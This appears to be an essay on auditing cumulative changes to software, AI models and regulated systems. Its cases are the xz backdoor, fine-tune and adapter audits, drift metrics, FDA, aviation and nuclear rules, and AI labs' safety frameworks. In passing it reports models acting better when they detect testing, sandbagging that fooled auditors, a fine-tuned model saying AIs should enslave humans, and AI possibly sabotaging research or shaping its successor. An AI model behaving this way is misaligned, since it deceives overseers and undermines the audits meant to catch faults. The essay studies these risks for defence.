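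In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor that let its owner run commands on affected computers. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems, when a developer noticed that logins were using too much computing time. Freund (2024) made the discovery public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

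The attacker had put one part of the backdoor in the project's public repository and another only in the release package, the archive that Linux distributions download and build from. According to the project's website, Tukaani, the files in the repository were harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository. So a reviewer could have read every commit there and found no working backdoor. Jia Tan had earned the right to publish the package through years of acceptable contributions, and nobody was comparing the package with the reviewed code.

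This attack violated the condition that the record of changes be complete. Even someone who noticed the extra file might have ignored it, because release packages often contain legitimate files that aren't in the repository.

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues consider several remedies in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). A project could require a second person to approve each change, but this would cover only changes that go through the repository. It could also keep a public log of every published package, which would expose any that an outsider had published in a maintainer's name. A log would have helped less here, because Jia Tan really was a maintainer.

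### Does the product match its record?

A change audit covers a product only if the product consists of nothing but the baseline and the recorded changes. For software, *reproducible builds* can help prove this. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that computers run. If a build is reproducible, anyone can compile the same source and get exactly the same file, so a different file means that something else went in. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes this as an independently verifiable path from source to binary. Users of this method still have to trust the compiler, and a related effort aims to reduce the need for that trust by building the compiler and other tools from source.

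A reproducible build alone would not have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils. Anyone who honestly compiled the release package would have got the same backdoor as everyone else, and the matching files would have looked reassuring. Somebody also had to check that the package matched the repository, or avoid the package altogether, as Arch Linux did when it began building XZ directly from the repository just before the backdoor's discovery became public.

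Comparing the finished products doesn't depend on the record. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compiled XZ versions from before and after the attack, and had language models summarise the functions that had changed and classify the difference as malicious or harmless. GPT-5 classified it as malicious, whether given its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified it as malicious when given GPT-5's summaries, but as harmless when given its own. This is encouraging, but it is a single, famous case that may have been in GPT-5's training data.

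Developers can apply the same idea to models. Suppose a developer records a released model as a specific baseline plus a specific adapter. The auditor can add the adapter to the baseline and compare each resulting weight with the released one. This check is quick and would reveal any other change to the weights, but it doesn't show how the adapter was produced.

To check that the recorded data and settings produced the model, the auditor has to repeat the training with them. This is affordable for a small fine-tune, but for a large model it costs about as much as the original training. The order in which chips add up numbers can vary, so two runs with the same data and settings may end with slightly different weights. The auditor then has to accept small differences, and a small unrecorded change could go undetected.

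Spot checks take less computation. If the developer saved 100 checkpoints during training, the auditor can pick ten of the stretches between them at random and repeat only those. This has a 90% chance of catching a developer who departed from the record in 20 of the 100 stretches, but only a 10% chance if the developer did so in only one. Even a perfect match proves only that the record is complete. The recorded data can still be unsafe, as the experiments with number lists and hidden preferences showed.

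The baseline needs checking too, because an adapter is a change to one particular model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before combining them, and found that one came from the older Llama 3 and another was practically empty. Of four adapters for a Mistral model, two were actually for slightly different versions. Both were normal in size, so only the version check caught them. That check relies on the version the adapter's maker declares, so it is better at catching accidental mismatches than deliberately false declarations.

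### Measuring the total change

The simplest defence against drift is to compare each new version with an old, fixed one. Suppose each update lowers a model's score by 0.2 points on a test of 1,000 questions. In the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between two closely related versions was 0.6 points, so nobody would notice the loss from one update. After 20 such updates, the latest version scores 4 points below the first. By then the two versions may get different questions right, which raises the standard error, but only to 1.3 points even if their results are completely unrelated. The loss is about three times that size, so it is hard to miss.

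Developers shouldn't compare new versions only with the first one, because that would miss the loss of later improvements. They could also keep the best version so far and test each new version against both, which would take less testing than comparing it with every approved version.

A fixed baseline also helps only with what the auditor measures. Guo and colleagues checked every new version against the original model and briefly retrained any whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 5%. The safety score still fell by almost 11%, perhaps because it also counts truthfulness and bias, which the check didn't measure. In their tests, the check added only 1.5 points to the final score after training on three subjects, far less than keeping the training away from the safety-related directions.

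Some changes don't show up in average scores. *RADE* (2026) proposes to measure the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a human. If $g_t(x)$ is the kind of response that version $t$ gives to request $x$, this share is

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[\, g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x) \,\right].$$

The same formula works for versions that are far apart. If each of 30 updates changes the response to 1% of requests, the last version may differ from the first on 0% to 30% of requests, depending on whether the changes cancel out or add up. The auditor can't tell which happened from the 30 separate measurements, and has to compare the first version with the last. The measure also doesn't detect when answers become false or flattering if the model still answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as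 well.

To catch interactions, a developer has to examine the accumulated changes together. Ten changes can form more than 1,000 combinations, but only one combination will reach users, so the developer can start by testing that one. If it has a problem, removing changes and retesting (ablation) may show which ones are responsible.

Reviewing many changes at once can make the check less accurate. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) measured this with Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by fuzzing a new version of a program for ten minutes. Lily records the program's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if some input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

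Lily caught 90% of backdoors when it compared single commits, with false alarms on 0.2% of harmless ones. When it compared whole releases, it caught 83%, with a false alarm rate of 4.3%. Part of the difference in detection comes from the older releases, which had less developed test programs. But comparing releases can detect tampering that never passed through the repository. In 2011, attackers replaced the official download of vsFTPd, a file server, with a backdoored copy that differed from the previous release in 1,407 lines. Lily narrowed these down to seven. The researchers think Lily would have stopped three real attacks, which do not include the one on XZ Utils. Lily also cannot find a backdoor that is already in the old version, so the researchers recommend a full audit before a project starts using Lily.

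Developers can also limit how far a model may move from its baseline. A limit on the size of the change in the weights is easy to enforce, but size is a poor measure of harm. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) studied an ordinary fine-tune after which a safety classifier flagged about 14 percentage points more of a model's Korean answers. Two random changes of the same size had no detectable effect, while a quarter of the fine-tune's change still raised the rate by four points. A limit loose enough to allow useful training could therefore also allow the harmful part of a change.

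Restricting the direction of the change, as Guo and colleagues did, seems more promising. After fine-tuning on three subjects, their model was much safer than one with ordinary fine-tuning and scored only 1.3 points lower on the new subjects. *Retrievable Gradients* avoids accumulation by storing each update outside the model and applying only the relevant ones to each question. The weights return to the baseline after every answer, and performance kept improving as the store grew. An auditor would still have to consider which stored updates might be used together in the same answer.

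Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy for approving medical software updates can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

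## What happened when medicine, aviation and nuclear power approved changes one at a time?

Many countries already audit nuclear power plants roughly the way Feng and colleagues suggest for medical software. Operators make small changes on their own authority, and about once a decade they re-examine the entire plant. The United States allows the small changes but doesn't require the ten-year review. For decades, makers of medical devices and aircraft have won approval for new products by comparing them with old ones, and in both industries some of those products later injured or killed people.

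### Medical devices and their ancestors

In the United States, companies bring most moderate-risk medical devices to market through the 510(k) procedure. The company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as it raises no different questions of safety. The company usually doesn't need a clinical trial.

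The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Some of these chains go back to devices sold before May 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad power to review devices before sale. Nobody had to prove that those devices were safe. In the induction argument's terms, auditors checked the steps after $V_0$ but not $V_0$ itself.

Surgical mesh, a synthetic net that supports weakened tissue, is the best-known example of what can go wrong. In 2017, Carl Heneghan and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* that the clearances of 61 mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse (in which organs such as the bladder sag into the vagina) all traced back to two products, from 1985 and 1996. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The 1996 product was ProteGen, a sling for urinary incontinence. Its maker, Boston Scientific, withdrew it in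 1999 because of complications, but the withdrawal did not cancel the clearances that relied on it.

A device cleared by comparison with a bad one isn't necessarily bad itself. Ethicon's TVT sling, which had ProteGen as a predicate, later did well in clinical trials, and surgeons still use it. The comparison with ProteGen added nothing to the evidence from those trials. Mesh implanted through the vagina for prolapse did worse. In 2016 the FDA moved it to the highest risk class, which required manufacturers to prove that each product was safe and effective. In April 2019 the agency ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not done so. The FDA had in effect switched from auditing changes to auditing whole systems, but only after many patients had received the implants.

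The FDA does guard against drift within a single product. A manufacturer can make minor changes to a cleared device without a new submission, but under FDA guidance it should compare the changed device with the last version the FDA cleared. Several changes that are each too small to require a new submission can therefore require one together. A fixed baseline like this stopped the steady decline in Feng and colleagues' simulation. However, each new clearance resets the baseline, so this comparison can't prevent drift along a chain of clearances like the one for mesh.

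### Approving updates in advance

Repeated submissions are especially burdensome for manufacturers that keep retraining their AI software, so the FDA accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes a class of future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission for each significant modification, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

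A plan has three parts. The first lists the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the results an update has to achieve. The third assesses their benefits and risks, and must cover how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. For example, the maker of a program that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans might ask permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided its sensitivity on a reserved set of scans stays above a stated figure.

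The law behind these plans also keeps unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for other companies' products. A company that uses such a device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later updated under the plan.

Under a change control plan, the regulator reviews the procedure for making changes rather than each change. This is reasonable for a program with one task and an agreed measure of success. It depends heavily on the manufacturer foreseeing what an update might damage, because the protocol tests only for foreseen damage.

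### An unchanged sensor on a changed aircraft

The US government first approved the Boeing 737's design in 1967 by issuing a type certificate. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, it amended that certificate instead of issuing a new one. The MAX had new engines, new winglets and flight software called MCAS. MCAS could tilt the small wing at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It activated on both of the MAX flights that crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

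The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. Under the Changed Product Rule, a modified aircraft design normally has to meet the latest safety regulations only for the change and the "areas affected by the change", while a new design has to meet them throughout. The MAX therefore complied with a mixture of regulations, some dating from 1967 and some newer than Boeing's application. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a modified 737. The process dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond.

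The angle-of-attack sensor, which measured the angle of the nose, is the clearest example. Boeing had not changed it from the previous 737, and MCAS had no effect on how it worked, so it was neither a change nor an area affected by one. But the sensor could affect MCAS, because a false reading could make the software push the nose down in normal flight. Both accidents appeared to involve this interaction. The old mistake in FFmpeg became dangerous in much the same way. In a later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the audit to "areas affecting a change".

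MCAS itself also changed while the FAA was certifying the aircraft. Boeing had designed it for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses to match. One calculation relied on FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by

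$$4 \times 0.27 = 1.08 \text{ degrees},$$

which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The team found no studies that supported the guidance on timing. MCAS could also reset and repeat its command, which is second on the FAA's 2021 list, so the movement did not have to stop at one degree.

The FAA knew about MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments, and few people at the agency saw the complete system. The team believed that FAA engineers with all the details would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that decided on training was not fully aware of the system. In 2021, when Boeing settled a criminal charge, it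 admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The MAX is therefore a poor test of how change audits work when the record is honest and complete, although the sensor would have been outside the audit's scope even with a perfect record.

### Looking at the whole aircraft

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective", counting pilots and maintenance crew as part of the system. They would assume that a change affects the entire aircraft until someone shows otherwise. According to the team, the Changed Product Rule was designed to work that way, but Boeing presented each change separately, with the areas it affected. The review also called for mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft, and criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety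 features and needs a new certificate.

This would still be a change audit, because the amount of work would depend on how much the change matters to the aircraft, but the company could no longer decide at the start which parts were irrelevant. It is also a more modest remedy than certifying every modified aircraft from scratch, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep building the old model.

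In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which instructed the FAA to revise its process to evaluate proposed changes from the same whole-aircraft perspective. In 2024, the FAA updated its rule on system safety assessments. The team had urged the FAA to speed up this update because the expert advice behind it dated from 2001. That year the FAA also began requiring aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards.

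### Changes that a nuclear operator can make alone

Since 1962, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor have let operators make some changes to a plant without prior approval, under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and the calculations showing that it could withstand certain accidents. According to the current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

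- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the report, in the likelihood of a malfunction of important equipment, or in the consequences of either;
- make a new type of accident possible, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the methods of calculation in the report.

Operators also need an amendment if the change conflicts with the technical specifications in their licence. Otherwise they can go ahead, but they must record why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

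The NRC added the word "minimal" to the rule in 1999. The older version required approval for any change that *might* increase the probability or consequences of an accident, and the NRC concluded that reading it strictly created a lot of work for no clear safety benefit. There had also been too little control in at least one case. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, says that Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut had been refuelled in a way its design basis did not cover, which led in 1995 to questions about changes made without approval.

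For radiation doses, the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) treats an increase as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining margin, the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. If $L$ is the limit and $d_0$ the dose before any changes, then an operator who makes $n$ changes and uses the full allowance each time ends with a dose $d_n$ given by

$$L - d_n = 0.9^n\,(L - d_0).$$

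In one of the NRC's examples, an accident has a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300 rem. The margin is 275 rem, so the first change may add 27.5 rem. With no other restriction, the dose could reach about 169 rem after seven changes and 273 rem after 22, without any change needing approval because of the dose increase.

Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected to this before the rule took effect. In comments attached to the committee's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), Wallis pointed out that successive cuts of 10%, or any other percentage, eventually reduce the margin to practically nothing. Wallis suggested admitting that the purpose was to let plants approach the limits at a manageable rate, which Wallis wrote might be the right policy but seemed quite different from allowing only minimal changes.

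For some accidents, a second restriction takes effect much sooner. The NRC's guideline for a fuel-handling accident is 75 rem, so the operator in the example could make one full step and most of another before needing approval. Some committee members thought such guidelines gave enough protection, but the committee as a whole still wanted the NRC to justify the 10% figure and explain how it would keep frequent use of the allowance from eroding the margins.

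The total can grow like this because operators have to judge each change against the plant as it now is, including earlier changes. If the NRC instead used the FDA's baseline, the last version the regulator reviewed, all the unreviewed changes together could add no more than 27.5 rem. Two commenters feared that the new rule would make them search all their past evaluations and use the most conservative result as the baseline. The NRC assured them that the rule wouldn't require this, although such a comparison is a good defence against drift.

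The NRC originally proposed that operators report how each change affected the probability or consequences of accidents, so that its staff could track the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. The NRC also worried that when operators evaluated several changes together, an improvement in one place might hide a loss in another. To address both concerns, an auditor has to examine each change separately and then assess their combined effect.

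### When the yardstick changes too

The criterion about methods of calculation exists because an operator can make a plant look safer without changing it. In the NRC's example, an operator calculates how much stress an earthquake would put on the pipes, assuming a damping value of 0.5% (damping describes how quickly the shaking dies down). Raising the value to 2% lowers the calculated stress, and the operator could then use the apparent extra margin to justify a real change to the plant. A new method therefore needs approval unless its results are conservative or essentially the same as the old ones, or the NRC has already approved it for that use.

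In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening this criterion as part of what it calls its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that operators could change some methods without approval if they use an NRC-approved programme for checking that their models are reliable. As with the FDA's change control plans, the regulator would approve a procedure and leave individual decisions to the company. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a second change that would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal.

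Such results could make drift easier to detect. A figure for the chance of core damage combines the effects of many parts of the plant, so an operator could compare this year's figure with one from ten years ago. Comparing it only with the figure from before the latest change would not help. The proposal was still pending in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that, at that time, a different measure became the first major reactor rule finalised under the same presidential order.

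### The ten-year review

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, recommends examining the whole plant as well. Its *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. A draft of its replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the reasons for that interval. Within ten years, the combined effects of modifications may have made the plant less safe, equipment has aged, experienced staff have left, and scientists may have learned something new about earthquakes or floods.

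The draft divides the review into 14 subjects, including plant design, the actual condition of equipment, hazards, staff and emergency planning. The operator then combines the findings in a global assessment, which must also consider how problems in different areas affect one another. The process can take up to three years. Unlike under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator compares the plant with current safety standards, whereas a change audit may find nothing wrong with a plant that stayed the same while the standards improved.

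The United States relies on continuous oversight instead. NRC inspectors work at every plant, and the agency can impose new requirements when it finds a problem. When an operator applies to renew its licence, the NRC concentrates on ageing. Its principle is that normal regulation has kept the rest of the plant's licensing basis adequate. This reasoning resembles the induction argument for change audits, but the NRC also has inspectors to catch mistakes.

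The IAEA draft says that a continuous programme can achieve the same results as a ten-year review if it has the right scope, frequency, depth and rigour. It adds that operators can then make improvements as problems arise instead of facing a long list of them once a decade. But it also says that routine and special reviews are generally not comprehensive enough to meet the IAEA's requirement for systematic safety assessment, so the burden of proof falls on a country that skips the ten-year review.

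Accident records can hardly settle the matter, because severe accidents are too rare. Periodic reviews don't guarantee safety, since a review won't correct an old estimate of how high a tsunami could be unless it reassesses that estimate. Japan held periodic reviews before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster of 2011, but the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident listed periodic safety reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards among the areas where Japanese practice fell short of international practice.

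The NRC's 2026 proposal would allow licence renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. Power Magazine quotes the agency's view that operators are "effectively detecting and resolving aging issues in a timely manner". That is a good argument for longer renewals as far as ageing is concerned, but it doesn't show that anyone is adding up the effects of the many modifications operators have made without prior approval.

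### What an AI developer could borrow

The whole-aircraft presumption suits neural networks even better than it suits aircraft. An engineer can use drawings and measurements to show that a new winglet has no effect on the brakes. A developer who fine-tunes a model can't rule out effects this way, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The developer should assume that a fine-tune affects everything and test the complete model. A narrower audit can sometimes be enough for the code around the model, where parts have defined functions.

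The NRC's rule for small changes would be much harder to copy. It works because the safety analysis report lists the function of each important part of the plant, and because there is a legal limit in rem from which to measure the margin. A system card mostly contains a model's test results. It has no list of components and functions for an auditor to check, and nobody knows how far a model with a 98% refusal rate is from causing a disaster. A developer could still adopt a rule such as "no more than 10% of the remaining margin", but the number would give a false impression of precision.

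Controlling for changes in the test is more practical. AI developers often replace their evaluations because models have seen the questions in training or have become too good at them. If the model and the test change at the same time, a better score may come from either. When a nuclear plant operator compares an old calculation method with a new one, the NRC expects the operator to apply both to the same plant conditions. Similarly, an AI developer can run the old and new tests on both the old and new models before retiring the old test or model.

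Developers can also compare a model with a fixed old baseline fairly easily, because they can keep an exact copy of every version and run it next to the latest one. Nuclear operators can't restore a plant to its 1985 condition for such a comparison. Ten years between full reviews would still be far too long for AI models, because many are out of use before a nuclear operator would have finished one review.

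Products in the three industries, such as pumps, also work the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but some AI models can often tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves better during tests, update after update could be approved under a plan like the FDA's based on scores that don't reflect how the model behaves in normal use.

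## When should a change trigger a new audit of the whole system?

A full audit after every prompt edit would cost far too much, and one every ten years would come too late. Developers and lawmakers therefore need a trigger, an event or measurement that shows the last full audit no longer covers the system in use. Each of the six main candidates misses some changes that should prompt a new audit.

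| Trigger | A case it would miss |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A harmful update released the week after the audit |
| Compute added since the last audit | A short fine-tune on insecure code |
| Measured gain in capability | An update that makes the model flatter its users but no cleverer |
| Change of use | A backdoor in a model that keeps doing the same job |
| Distance from the last audited version | A flaw that the audited version already had |
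| Incident | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the model |

Added compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a small change will affect a model's behavior. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and now fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tune adds about one five-millionth of the original compute. Yet fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it say that AIs should enslave humans.

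A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same, if someone finds a better way to prompt it or writes better software around it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A trigger that depends on changes to the model would miss such a gain, which is a good argument for scheduling some audits on fixed dates.

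### Rules that counted compute

Early company rules relied on *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation in training with how efficiently it is used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computation and efficiency both triple, so effective compute grows ninefold.

In its original framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in just under four months and quadruples in about seven and a half.

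*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that Anthropic's fourfold steps in compute might be too long. It cited in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability could conceivably emerge within a threefold increase, in which case Anthropic would find it late. One ability is weak evidence for the right interval, but the same objection applies to any fixed multiple.

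Both parts of Anthropic's old rule dealt well with small changes. The rule compared each new model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so ten successive 15% increases in compute would have counted as a fourfold increase. The six-month limit covered fine-tuning, whose effects are hard to express as compute.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic now relies mainly on a schedule, publishing Risk Reports every three to six months regardless of releases. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

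The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". A System Card can count as a public analysis, so each release can raise the baseline for the next, and a series of modest releases might never trigger the early analysis. The regular Risk Report protects against this drift because it must assess overall risk at least every six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses drift more directly. After a round of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a product), the company compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full "critical capability assessment", so the comparison includes all the small gains made since then. The company also sets alert thresholds below its danger levels to leave a safety buffer for progress between assessments.

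However, a large gain in capability does not by itself require a new full assessment. Google DeepMind must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had only the capability condition. The second condition spares the company an unnecessary assessment when a model gets better at, say, translation. But the company now has to form an opinion about the risk before deciding whether to examine it closely. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, likewise criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

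OpenAI measures models against fixed danger thresholds. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. The thresholds stay the same as a model is updated, but somebody still has to notice when a series of small updates has brought the model close to one. The framework also covers changes of use, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Fine-tunes of a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

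For covered models, OpenAI runs automated tests before every deployment and adds slower "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. This is a sensible way to ration full audits, as long as the automated tests can detect the changes that call for one.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers depend mostly on capability. That is reasonable for weak models, which could hardly cause the catastrophic harm these frameworks address. It is less reasonable for strong models, because an update that made a model more likely to misuse its capabilities without changing them might not trigger a new assessment.

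### Two alarms before a release

OpenAI had to respond to two of these triggers in the summer of 2026. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other was a measured gain in capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that, after a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

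According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Much of the new scrutiny concerned the research environment around the models. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which a model could use tools, but it now required this for models above a certain level of ability. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

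An audit required only before release would have come too late here, because both alarms concerned risks during development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company admitted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

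### How the law treats small changes

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count, much as under the FDA's change control plans. The definition refers to a single change and includes no method for adding up several minor ones. These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

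As a rough criterion, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This criterion is meant to assign responsibility, not to detect danger, and nearly all fine-tunes fall far below the threshold. It can also miss a series of changes. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, none exceeds the threshold, although together they have added 90%.

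Developers of the most capable models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to meet their duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Further training, new integrations with other products or a serious incident could all have this effect.

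Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, so several small gains can together require an update. It can also skip the update if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exemption for an upcoming model avoids duplicate work, but people may keep using the old model after the new one arrives.

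When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold. This is a good idea for any full audit, because the people who have just examined the system are well placed to say what would make their conclusions outdated.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The law covers a model once its training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than $10^{26}$ operations, so many small changes can together bring a model under it. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified version" or specify how many small changes would amount to one.

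### Outside auditors and a compulsory wait

Under most of these rules, the company that wants to release a model decides whether the model needs a new audit. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in special cases, and GovAI calls one of the conditions a very high bar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

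The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that would require outside testing and place independent evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the evaluators would have "employee-like access". With that access, they could notice an important change as it happened, without waiting for the company to declare it.

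The wait would protect the baseline by giving auditors time to examine one fixed version before it writes code and training data for its successor. If that version has a hidden fault, the fault could otherwise influence many later changes before the next scheduled audit. Time alone may not be enough, because the auditors in the sandbagging contest did badly even after 160 person-hours. The law would also have to specify which older model the new one must be "much stronger" than, or a developer could avoid the wait by making many modest improvements.

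Some critics want a stricter rule. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit themselves. The group thinks a limit on total risk, enforced by independent assessors, would be better still, but harder to prepare and carry out.

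Other critics object to slowing down at all. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of an earlier Anthropic proposal that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because some competitors would never agree to one. Giansiracusa's objection is serious against a voluntary wait but weaker against outside testing and resident evaluators, which don't depend on rivals slowing down. Sacks's charge is about who would benefit from the law, not how much time auditors need.

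### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how change audits and full audits work together. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a year, of which 1% are harmful. Change review catches 80% of the harmful ones, and a yearly full audit catches half of what remains. The average number left after the audit is

$$200 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.8) \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.2.$$

So of two harmful changes a year, an average of 0.4 get through review and 0.2 also get through the audit, which is one every five years. Flaws that the audit finds have been live for six months on average. Even a perfect yearly audit would not shorten that time, whereas review stops harmful changes before anyone uses them.

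| Assumption | Harmful changes or pairs left after one year |
|---|---|
| Review and audit, as above | 0.2 |
| Review only | 0.4 |
| Audit only | 1.0 |
| Review and audit both struggle with subtle flaws | 0.32 |
| Review and audit miss the same flaws | 0.4 |
| Four independent audits a year | 0.09 |
| Harm arises only from pairs of changes | 1.0 |

The assumption that review catches 80% of harmful changes is probably optimistic for fine-tunes. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, with all its tools, caught 56% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. If review caught 56%, an average of 0.88 harmful changes would get through it, and 0.44 would remain undetected after the audit.

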